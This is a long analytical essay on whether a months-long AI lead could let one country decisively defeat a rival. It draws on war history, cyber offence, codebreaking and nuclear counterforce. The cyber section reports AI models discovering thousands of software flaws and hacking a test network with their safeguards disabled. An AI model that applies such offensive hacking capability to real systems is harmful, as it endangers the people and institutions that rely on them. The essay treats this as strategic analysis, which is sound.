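RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* divides warfare into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and attack and defence in cyberspace. AI could help both sides of each contest. For example, it can search satellite images for missile launchers, but it can also design decoys that look like them. A lead in AI research doesn't guarantee an advantage in all four contests, because a country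 might get better at finding targets but fall behind in quantity. To defeat a major power with acceptable losses, the leading country would simultaneously need a large enough advantage in each contest that mattered.

*Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, offers a framework for explaining how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence as AGI develops. This is a broader question than RAND's. A country could gain influence without being able to win a war, for example by supplying AI to other countries, so a lead could matter a good deal without being militarily decisive.

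### Could China's factories outweigh an American research lead?

The contest between quantity and quality is the most important of RAND's four for China, which manufactures far more than the United States. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes an example from the RAND report in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War.

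In the best-known version of Lanchester's model, a force's strength is the quality of each weapon multiplied by the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. If China built three times as many drones as the United States, each American drone would have to be nine times as effective for the two forces to be equal.

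The model assumes that every drone can reach and shoot at the enemy. If better American software could jam the whole swarm at once, or if missiles destroyed the drones in their warehouses, China's larger number of drones wouldn't help. A large enough lead in AI might make that possible. With a lead of a few months, China's drones would run on software nearly as good as America's, and numbers would probably matter more.

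Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, made a similar point on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. He thought China was most likely to "eat our lunch" in converting AI into physical products, which he called "turning bits into atoms". Davidson and MacAskill also ask whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Such a country might, for example, find it easier to seize land, override objections and direct investment into factories.

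China's advantage would be greatest in the first phase, when AI directs human workers. A country with many factories, suppliers and experienced workers could act on AI's instructions at once, while one with better AI but fewer factories would first have to build more. China's shortage of chips would limit this advantage, because AI supervisors and robots need computing power too. But running existing models in factories may take less computing power than competing at the frontier of AI research, and China could use open models that it already has.

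If AI let the United States automate its factories well before China did, American production could overcome China's head start in industry over several years. The lead needed depends on the size of that head start. Suppose China began with twice as much of the relevant industry, and each country's output doubled every year once it had automated. The United States would then have to automate a year before China to match its output. With a six-month lead, it would produce only about 70 percent as much as China and would not catch up while both kept growing at that rate.

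## What have past technological leads achieved?

Aschenbrenner's main historical evidence is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. He writes in Situational Awareness that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, at least as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 people and 31 tanks and destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights.

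### How one-sided was the Gulf War?

Historical sources support most of these figures. In *Victory Misunderstood*, the military analyst Stephen Biddle (1996) puts the coalition's losses at 240 of its 795,000 troops, and the magazine American Heritage counts 147 Americans killed in action. Aschenbrenner's total is probably higher because it includes accidents. The figure of 3,000 tanks also looks plausible. According to Biddle, bombing destroyed about 48 percent of the Iraqi tanks in the area and left some 2,000, which implies that it destroyed about 1,850. VII Corps, the coalition's main armoured force, then destroyed up to 1,350 more and lost no more than 36 armoured vehicles to enemy fire.

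More than half of Iraq's tank losses probably came before the 100-hour ground war, during about six weeks of air attack that Aschenbrenner doesn't mention. He also seems to be wrong about troop numbers. Biddle found that the coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis overall, though not in many of the most important battles.

The coalition's loss rate in the 1991 Gulf War was less than a tenth of Israel's in the Six-Day War of 1967, which was itself a famously easy victory. Most published forecasts of coalition casualties were more than ten times too high.

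### Technology, skill and Iraqi mistakes

Biddle thinks technology kept coalition losses low in the 1991 Gulf War only because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes and well-trained coalition troops exploited them. Many people concluded instead that technology had won the war almost by itself. If better equipment alone explained the low losses, units with older equipment should have lost more. But US Marines attacked mostly in tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights, bigger guns or newer armour of the Army's M1A1s, and they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. American units in M1A1s had also nearly always lost when they fought hundreds of mock battles at the Army's desert training centre in California against a skilled opponent with simulated T-72s, Iraq's best tank.

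In the battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, three company-sized American cavalry units destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of their own to Iraqi fire. The Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles revealed the tanks' positions from thousands of metres away and couldn't stop a shell. The Guard's forward posts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming. Many crews seem to have mistaken the first explosions for an air raid and left their tanks for the shelters.

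The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, built a detailed computer simulation of the battle. Biddle used its results to ask what would have happened if the Iraqis had avoided their two main mistakes, or if the Americans had lacked some of their technology.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
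| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions only | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning only | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions only | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

Even with all their technology, the Americans lost more than 70 percent of their vehicles against a defender who made no mistakes. In another run, the Americans had all their technology and the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American formation was badly spread out, as a poorly trained unit's might be. The Americans lost more than 25 vehicles in that run.

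These results partly support Aschenbrenner, because a single mistake was enough for the better-equipped side to win with almost no losses. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the difference between skilled and unskilled armies but changes little between equally skilled ones. A superintelligence might spot mistakes that no human commander would notice, in which case almost any army would count as unskilled. But a rival six months behind would have an AI nearly as good, which would surely advise it to dig in its tanks, though the rival would still need soldiers who could do so properly.

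The political scientist Daryl Press disagreed with Biddle and thought that either better technology or better skill alone was enough to produce a rout. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) describes the two battles Press relied on. At the Burqan oil field, Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack without loss, which suggests that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin, Iraqi tanks fired from close range but, Press argued, couldn't penetrate the M1A1's armour, which suggests that technology was enough.

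Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were mainly defending, which is much easier than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits but still destroyed four M1A1s. He also pointed out that Press wanted to explain why the coalition won so easily, while he himself wanted to explain why it lost fewer people than any comparable attacker in history.

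Press's question matters more for Aschenbrenner's claim, which requires only acceptable losses, not record-low ones. Given the forecasts, the coalition would presumably have accepted ten times as many deaths. But Press (2001) doesn't attribute the victory to weapons alone either. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, he calls air power neither sufficient nor necessary for the victory. He gives more weight to the training and equipment of American and British ground troops, and to Iraq's poor timing in invading Kuwait.

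### A lead already in service

When the Gulf War air campaign began in 1991, American forces had been using stealth aircraft since 1983 and the M1A1 tank since the mid-1980s, so they had already done most of the slow work of adopting them. Even so, more than five months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the first coalition air strikes, partly because the United States tried sanctions first. The historian Lawrence Freedman, in *The International Politics of the Gulf War*, thinks the coalition could not have liberated Kuwait by force if Saudi Arabia had refused to let American troops in. A country with a six-month lead could use up most of it moving weapons it already had and securing bases for them.

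The figure of 20 to 30 years is Aschenbrenner's own estimate, and the gap varied by weapon. The T-72 was only about a dozen years older than the M1A1, and it was newer than the Marines' tanks. China has also had 35 years to study the Gulf War. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) argues that Chinese military writers learned mainly about technology and joint operations, and overlooked how much training contributed to the coalition's victory. If so, China might repeat some of Iraq's mistakes, but it is unlikely to start 20 years behind in everything.

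The victory also didn't end the conflict. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and Freedman calls the war "not decisive in the traditional sense" because Iraq kept much of its army. This was largely the coalition's choice. It had a mandate to free Kuwait, and the American government didn't want to run Iraq. Freedman thinks the lesson for America's other opponents was to avoid regular battles and prepare for irregular war, which American troops later faced in Afghanistan and Iraq.

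### The atomic monopoly

Aschenbrenner also compares superintelligence to the beginning of the atomic era, when he thinks those who had the new weapon held "complete dominance" over those who didn't. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet one in August 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the United States dropping two atomic bombs on it, but it had been losing the war for years and was a much easier opponent than the Soviet Union.

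The American atomic stockpile was tiny at first. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found from declassified records that the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. It stored them in parts, and 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. Each bomb weighed about 10,000 pounds, and only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry it. The Air Force had about 30 of these planes in 1948, all based in New Mexico.

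By 1949 the United States was producing atomic bombs faster, and its war plan called for dropping 133 of them on 70 Soviet cities. That May, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, or to stop its army from advancing quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. On that assessment, four years of nuclear monopoly had not given the United States a decisive military advantage.

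The American atomic monopoly didn't deter the Soviet Union from blockading the western half of Berlin, which the Western powers held deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals that supplied it. President Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. American and British transport planes fed the city for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The monopoly may be one reason why Soviet fighters didn't shoot down the transports.

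In the same years Stalin rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and communists took full power across most of Eastern Europe. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the American bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak. The monopoly's greatest benefit may have been to prevent a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody knows whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

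The monopoly also ended sooner than Washington expected. American intelligence had estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies gave Moscow the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists built a close copy.

Aschenbrenner thinks the United States used its nuclear lead to offer other countries help with peaceful uses of the technology if they agreed not to build weapons, and he hopes it could do the same with a lead in superintelligence. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which contains that bargain, dates from 1968. By then five countries had nuclear weapons, and the United States had to negotiate the treaty with the Soviet Union.

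### The hydrogen bomb

The American lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter, and its length depends on which milestone one counts. On November 1, 1952, the United States exploded a device nearly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but it weighed more than 70 tonnes and no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a much less powerful bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and was small enough for a bomber. In November 1955, three years after the American test, it tested a full hydrogen bomb by dropping it from a plane. The United States first dropped a hydrogen bomb from a plane six months later, although it had kept a few for emergencies since 1954.

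It is hard to name anything the United States gained from this lead. The best candidate is the armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953. Members of the Eisenhower administration credited it partly to nuclear threats, but Stalin had died in March, and historians still disagree about what ended the war. The United States also had about 1,000 ordinary atomic bombs by then, so the threat hardly depended on the new weapon.

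### Ukraine and Iran

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with far more aircraft, missiles and warships than Ukraine had, and failed to take Kyiv. Ukraine later sank the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet and used missiles and small unmanned boats to drive much of the fleet out of the western Black Sea. The war is an imperfect test of technical superiority, though, because Western countries gave Ukraine intelligence and some weapons that were better than Russia's.

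Some of those weapons soon lost their advantage. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research centre in Washington, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS, was about 70 percent effective when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, he said, it was 6 percent effective because Russia had learned to jam it. Russia didn't need an equally good shell to do this. AI could help the leading country fix such weaknesses faster and help its rival find new ones.

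The 2026 war with Iran is a better test, because the technical gap was very large and favoured both attackers. The United States and Israel began bombing on February 28 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. Two days later, Johnson (2026) judged in *Commentary on the war in the Gulf* that Iran's Russian and Chinese air defences had proved inadequate. But he expected economics to matter more than the fighting, since Iran needed to hit only a few ships to do serious financial damage.

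Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the world's oil, and caused a global fuel crisis. Shuker and Milburn (2026) argue in *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* that Iran had prepared for such a war for two decades. In 2005 the Revolutionary Guards, its most powerful military force, decentralised their command so that units could keep fighting if the enemy killed their leaders. American planners had long known that Iran might close the strait but, according to two officials, underestimated its willingness to do so. Shuker and Milburn think Iran came out of the first months of war with more bargaining power than before.

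The United States and Iran reached an initial deal in June. According to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), it required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. In The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn’t Win the War*, former American ambassador James Jeffrey argues that nearly three years of fighting across the region, including this war, left Iran much weaker. He concedes that the United States and Israel failed to overthrow its government or end the nuclear threat.

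The ceasefire collapsed in July, and American forces were still bombing Iran four months later (Euronews, *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks*, 2026). By then the war had become politically damaging at home. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) describes President Trump turning towards diplomacy after his party's heavy defeat in the midterm elections. On November 10 Trump called the war "effectively over", while Tehran denied planning any talks (Euronews, *Trump says Iran war 'effectively over' as Tehran denies planned talks*, 2026). The crisis in the strait continued into December.

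The war shows that a country with much worse weapons and no nuclear ones can inflict greater losses than the stronger side is willing to accept. The United States never sent an army into Iran, so the war doesn't show that it couldn't have defeated Iran's forces. The war also weakens one of Aschenbrenner's smaller examples. He cites an attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of some 300 Iranian missiles, though more than half were in fact slow drones. That attack lasted one night, whereas in 2026 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates faced thousands of missiles and drones.

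Technical superiority has sometimes settled a political dispute. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days, until it agreed to withdraw from Kosovo. *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* notes that Kosovar forces were also fighting on the ground, but this didn't change the American view that air power was largely sufficient. In both Kosovo and Kuwait, the stronger side wanted its enemy to leave a small territory. In Iran, the stronger side wanted the government to fall, or at least to give up its nuclear programme. A country that used its AI lead to permanently shut down every rival AI programme would demand even more, and from stronger opponents.

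### Would an AI lead be different?

Defenders of the claim can reply that no past lead came with the ability to speed up all later research. The atomic bomb didn't help anyone design better aircraft or radar, so Soviet scientists could end the monopoly by solving one problem. If superintelligence speeds up military research as much as Aschenbrenner expects, a rival that copies one new weapon will soon face several more, so these cases would understate what an AI lead could do.

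In some older cases, a large technological gap led to conquest. At Omdurman in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost about 50 men, and Britain controlled Sudan for the next half-century. But two years earlier, at Adwa, Ethiopia had defeated an Italian army, partly because it had bought modern rifles and artillery from Europe.

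A handful of wars can't establish an upper limit on what superintelligence might do. Some of the countries that were ahead also chose to hold back: Truman didn't attack the Soviet Union, and the coalition didn't march on Baghdad. A government that expected permanent dominance might be less restrained. Still, these cases show that a lead of several years, even in nuclear weapons, doesn't automatically make a major power submit.

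The reply about faster research supports the claim about a lead of years more than the claim about a lead of months. At ten times the ordinary pace of research, an AI lead of about five months would open the same four-year gap that separated the United States from the Soviet Union in 1945. The AI leader would have that gap in many technologies at once instead of one, which is a large advantage. But it would have only about five months to turn its lead into weapons, while the United States had four years and after three of them had 50 unassembled bombs.

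## Could software alone be decisive before new weapons exist?

Software is the most promising weapon for a country whose lead lasts only months, because nobody has to manufacture it. A new missile might arrive years after the lead ends, but a country could copy an AI hacker onto thousands of machines in a day. Aschenbrenner relies on this advantage in Situational Awareness when he suggests that superhuman hacking alone might shut down a rival's armed forces.

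In the scenario *AI 2027*, American defence officials ask whether AI might become so good at hacking that a country six months ahead could leave its opponent "blind and defenseless". Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes the question as an example of worries that many defence thinkers share. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, argues that hacking will be among the first AI skills to affect relations between countries, partly because AI is improving quickly at coding.

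### What would the attack have to achieve?

To win a war with software alone, the leader would have to reach systems that have no outside connection, stay hidden until it attacked, and disable many of those systems at once. It would then have to keep them out of action long enough to take advantage, and leave the enemy with no means of retaliation.

Armed forces keep many of their most important computers on isolated networks. The political scientist Alex Weisiger argues that even AGI would have no reliable way into them (Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*). But Stuxnet, a program that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, got into an isolated network at an Iranian nuclear plant and wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges before its discovery in 2010. The operation took years, probably needed a person to carry the program inside, and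 set Iran back only temporarily. AI could write such a program much faster, but finding someone to carry it might still take months.

An army's radios, aircraft and air defences run different software, some of it decades old, so a flaw in one may be no use against the others. If an attacker had to disable 20 separate systems and had a 90 percent chance with each, its chance of disabling them all would be about 12 percent. The real odds might be better, because some systems share components and the attacker might not need to disable every one. AI would also help, since thousands of copies could work on different targets at once.

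The damage from a cyberattack must also last. As Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that Ukraine's army used. Ukraine switched to other links and kept fighting. Weisiger points out that Russia has had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal in that war but has never disabled Ukrainian society as a whole. A few hours of confusion might be enough to seize an island or sink part of a fleet if the attacker's forces were already in position. Defeating a major power would take much longer, and a nuclear-armed one could still retaliate if its command systems survived.

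The leader also couldn't rehearse the whole attack on the real targets without risking discovery. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists short-lived capabilities, unpredictable effects and fleeting superiority as characteristics of cyber conflict. A government would have to start a war with a great power relying on a weapon that it had never fully tested and that a routine software update might disable.

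### What the "AI 2027" team forecast

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), from the same team as the scenario, forecasts an AI cyberwar. It estimates how well each country's AI could hack and how much American attacks would slow Chinese AI research. It measures skill by how long a top five-person team would need for a hacking task that the AI completes in half of its attempts.

| Date in the scenario | American AI | Chinese AI | Slowdown of Chinese AI research |
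|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 5 hours | 2 hours | 2 percent |
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 3 percent |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 10 percent |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 40 percent |

By the end, American AI can do hacking tasks that would take the human team decades, and Chinese AI can do tasks that would take a year or two. Even this 50-fold advantage slows Chinese research by less than half, because China has moved its researchers to an isolated site and restricted what each of them knows. Dean tentatively expects both countries to approach a limit that favours defence during 2028.

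Dean based the forecast partly on a poll of ten people at a security workshop. The poll asked how much better American AI would have to be for three months of sabotage to add one month to the American lead. The combined answer was about 23 times better, measured by the length of the hacking tasks the AI can complete.

These are informed guesses about AI research rather than armed forces. An army has far more computers than one research site and can't protect them all equally well, so it might suffer more. Still, a 40 percent slowdown is much less severe than being "blind and defenseless". The American advantage also grows from fourfold to 50-fold in the last four months, when AI progress in the scenario is extremely fast. At the pace of the scenario's earlier months, a short lead would produce almost no slowdown.

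### How good at hacking did AI become in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The company's previous model, Opus 4.6, had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). When Anthropic launched a defensive programme called Project Glasswing, it reported that Mythos had found thousands within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos could also write the code to exploit such flaws. When Anthropic published the technical details, more than 99 percent of the flaws Mythos had found still had no fix.

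At one point, one company knew about thousands of secret weaknesses in widely used software, which is probably the closest anyone has come to the advantage Aschenbrenner describes. In June Amodei wrote that Mythos "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic consequence. He is right, but a tool can matter strategically without being enough to win a war. Axios also reported that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, so the advantage was probably brief.

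Britain's AI Security Institute tested newer models on Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network it has built. Zero Energy has stronger security than the small company network that Mythos broke into in April, and its designers didn't plant a way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

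The change from complete failure to complete success is evidence that a lead of months could matter in hacking. But the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. An army would have many more networks and people watching them.

Real attacks have changed less than test results have. On November 24 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also easy to detect because they were noisy, although future tools might be stealthier (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

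The attackers the NCSC described were largely using cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones, so their record is weak evidence about what a government could do with the best unreleased model. A week later the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title is much less reassuring than the November assessment.

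### Could AI break the enemy's codes?

A country that secretly broke its rival's encryption could read the rival's orders and perhaps forge new ones. Pruet and colleagues list such codebreaking among the scientific advances that could upset deterrence, because false messages and lost secrets make it easier for a crisis to escalate.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of codes that should resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems, The Record reported in *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). The attack needs a quantum computer, so software alone isn't enough to carry it out.

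A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack doesn't break the two main American standards for codes of this type. The panel expects the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to the new codes. NIST, the American standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

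AI companies have also found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, and these matter more for a surprise attack. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about them and haven't published the details. American officials urged a faster switch to newer codes but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). In a joint statement on December 5, the two companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

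Outsiders can't tell how much these weaknesses would expose a military network. Organisations need years to replace their encryption, so a country that found a serious flaw could keep exploiting it after its lead in AI had ended. But by then, the rival might have found the same flaw with its own AI and used it against the leader. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warned in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. Pruet and colleagues similarly argue that a good enough AI could work out technical secrets in general without stealing anything.

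Even complete success at codebreaking might not be decisive. The Allies read many German messages during most of the Second World War and still had to fight until 1945.

### Do the same models help defenders sooner?

AI has helped defenders find software flaws. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux project had fixed more than a thousand in its kernel in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In September, before attacks rose, software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates without a comparable increase in attacks (Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

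Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the fix. Dave Chismon of the NCSC thinks AI helps attackers more for now, because they mainly face technical problems while defenders mainly face organisational ones. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) gives examples of these organisational problems, such as getting someone to approve the money for a new server, agree to switch off a system for repairs, or accept the blame if a security change breaks something. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) says that defenders have to protect everything while an attacker needs to succeed only once, and warns that advanced AI could increase the attacker's advantage.

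An attacker needs only one success to steal a file or extort money from a hospital, but it has to succeed almost everywhere to disable an enemy's armed forces, because the defender needs only enough surviving forces to keep fighting. Armed forces can also disconnect equipment or order thousands of people to install a fix overnight, which few companies could do.

If both countries run the same software, the leader would also have to choose between using a flaw and fixing it. Telling the software's maker would get the rival the fix too, while keeping the flaw secret would leave the leader's own computers vulnerable. The rival's AI could then find the same flaw, perhaps six or seven months later if the current gap in hacking ability holds. Governments have faced this choice for decades, but AI makes it harder by finding thousands of flaws at once and giving rivals a good chance of finding the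 same ones soon.

### Setting traps the enemy cannot see

AI might also help a country win with its existing forces by setting traps that only a planner who looks far enough ahead can detect. Pruet and colleagues, who describe these traps, define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably judge the consequences, given limited time, computing power and information.

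Suppose one side can see eight decisions ahead and the other five. If a trap becomes visible only at the seventh decision, the first side can set it and the second can't see it. Seeing further wouldn't help with a trap at the fourth decision, which both sides would notice, or at the tenth, which neither would.

Pruet and colleagues add that some traps are worth setting even if they usually fail. If a trap gains ten points when the enemy falls for it and loses one when the enemy doesn't, it yields a net gain on average whenever the chance of success is above one in eleven. AI would make such traps easier to prepare, so a country that believed its rival was short-sighted might set many of them.

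Nobody has measured how many more decisions ahead a planner could look with a six-month lead. If each decision had ten options and the planner checked every one, looking one decision further would take ten times as much computing power, which is more than America's sevenfold advantage. Real AI systems ignore most bad options, so a better model could look much further ahead than this suggests, but the uncertainty of war also limits how far anyone can predict. A planner that predicts each step correctly 90 percent of the time would be right about all of the next eight steps only 43 percent of the time, so a trap that depends on all eight would fail more often than not.

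### How much can genius and speed win?

Weisiger doubts that better planning would produce easy victories, because capable enemies avoid being predictable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a superintelligence can't gain any advantage over someone who chooses at random. War offers more chances to outthink an opponent, and AI might find the best plan available, but that plan could still be a gamble. Germany's attack through the Ardennes in 1940 defeated France, yet the French and British could have surrounded the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner.

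Weisiger also expects a new military AI to have weaknesses that enemies could find. This has already happened in the board game Go, where in 2023 an amateur beat one of the strongest programs in 14 of 15 games by using a weakness that another program had discovered. A military with a six-month lead would have little time to find such weaknesses before relying on the system in a war.

On the ground, armies spread out, hide, and give up territory to gain time. An attacker that concentrates its forces gives the defender an easy target. AI might find the way to break through such defences with the fewest losses, but Weisiger thinks the losses would still be heavy: "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense".

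Speed might help more, because AI could direct drones faster than any human staff and overwhelm defences in one place. In Ukraine, though, each side has answered new drones with jamming and even simple nets. A weapon that works well also becomes the enemy's main target, so an army that relied on AI would constantly need to replace equipment. The leader would depend on its factories again, and a short lead gives it little time to expand them.

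Weisiger expects an army with AGI to have a real but limited advantage over an advanced army without it. The advantage would presumably be smaller against a rival only months behind. He says less about what a superintelligence might invent over several years, but that matters little here because a country with a short lead would have to fight mostly with existing weapons.

The officials in *AI 2027* also worry about propaganda, another weapon that needs no factory. Weisiger accepts that AI could fill a country with false messages, but he doubts that any wording could persuade leaders or soldiers to act against their most important interests. People who suspected that a message came from an enemy's AI might resist more strongly.

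Lindsay thinks AI can help armies observe and act, but that people will still have to supply judgement about goals and values. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, or even 2041, at approximately zero, so he doesn't examine how a lead in AGI would affect a war. His point about judgement matters even if that estimate is wrong. An AI could produce a plan in seconds, but a government might need days or weeks to decide whether to attack a nuclear power. The government could avoid that delay by letting the AI decide, but it would then be trusting an untested system with a decision that could start a nuclear war.

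## Could a short lead cancel a nuclear deterrent?

A country with a secure second-strike capability could lose every battle and still destroy the winner's largest cities. It only needs enough nuclear weapons left after an attack and someone able to order their use, so it doesn't have to match its rival in drones, hackers or AI models.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani first made this argument against AI dominance in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), in *Foreign Affairs*. They point out that the American economy is almost 15 times as large as Russia's and almost 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet Washington struggles to get either country to do what it wants.

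A country with nuclear weapons can still lose some conflicts. Winter-Levy told the podcast 80,000 Hours that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on which side is stronger than on which will accept a higher risk of nuclear war. A leader in AI might therefore win a fight over a distant island, because the follower wouldn't risk its cities over an island. But decisive superiority would also let the leader demand the end of the follower's AI programme or government, and those demands are the most likely to bring retaliation. To make them safely, the leader would have to disarm the follower before the lead ended.

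### Six things an attacker must do at once

In a June 2026 article, Pimpale gives the fullest recent argument that AI could make a counterforce strike succeed. He lists six requirements, all of which the attacker must meet at the same time.

| Requirement | Why it is hard now | How a leader in AI might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | The rival can fire as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles | Faster-arriving missiles, and hacking that causes doubt and delay |
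| Find and sink every missile submarine | The ocean hides them, and they must all sink within minutes | Radar and laser satellites, and underwater drones that follow each one |
| Find and destroy every mobile launcher | The trucks move and hide during a crisis | The same radar satellites |
| Destroy every silo | It takes almost a direct hit | More accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Interceptors cost more than missiles | Tens of thousands of cheap interceptors in orbit |
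| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Fallout could kill tens of millions of people | Accurate, very small warheads that might kill tens of thousands |

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has kept these requirements from being met. He expects hardware to be ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, and at that price a leader could afford all the necessary projects together. But some of the six need only better software, while others need thousands of new machines in orbit, so they would take very different lengths of time.

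### Silos and mobile launchers

Missiles that can destroy silos already exist. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. According to their summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance by 2017.

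Suppose an attacker aims two such warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeds or fails independently. With the accuracy of 1985, about 166 silos survive. With the accuracy of 2017, about two do. The rival's best protection is to launch before the warheads arrive, but it may not have time. Pimpale's longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the warning and order a response.

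Mobile launchers are much harder targets. During the 1991 Gulf War the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, and Russia and China have far more territory to hide theirs in. Lieber and Press think better satellites, drones and ground sensors have since made hiding harder.

A short AI lead could help most with this search. Winter-Levy thinks American satellites and listening stations probably already collect more data than analysts can process. An AI system that searched all of it could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to bomb. The leading country wouldn't need a new factory, and its rival might not notice the change.

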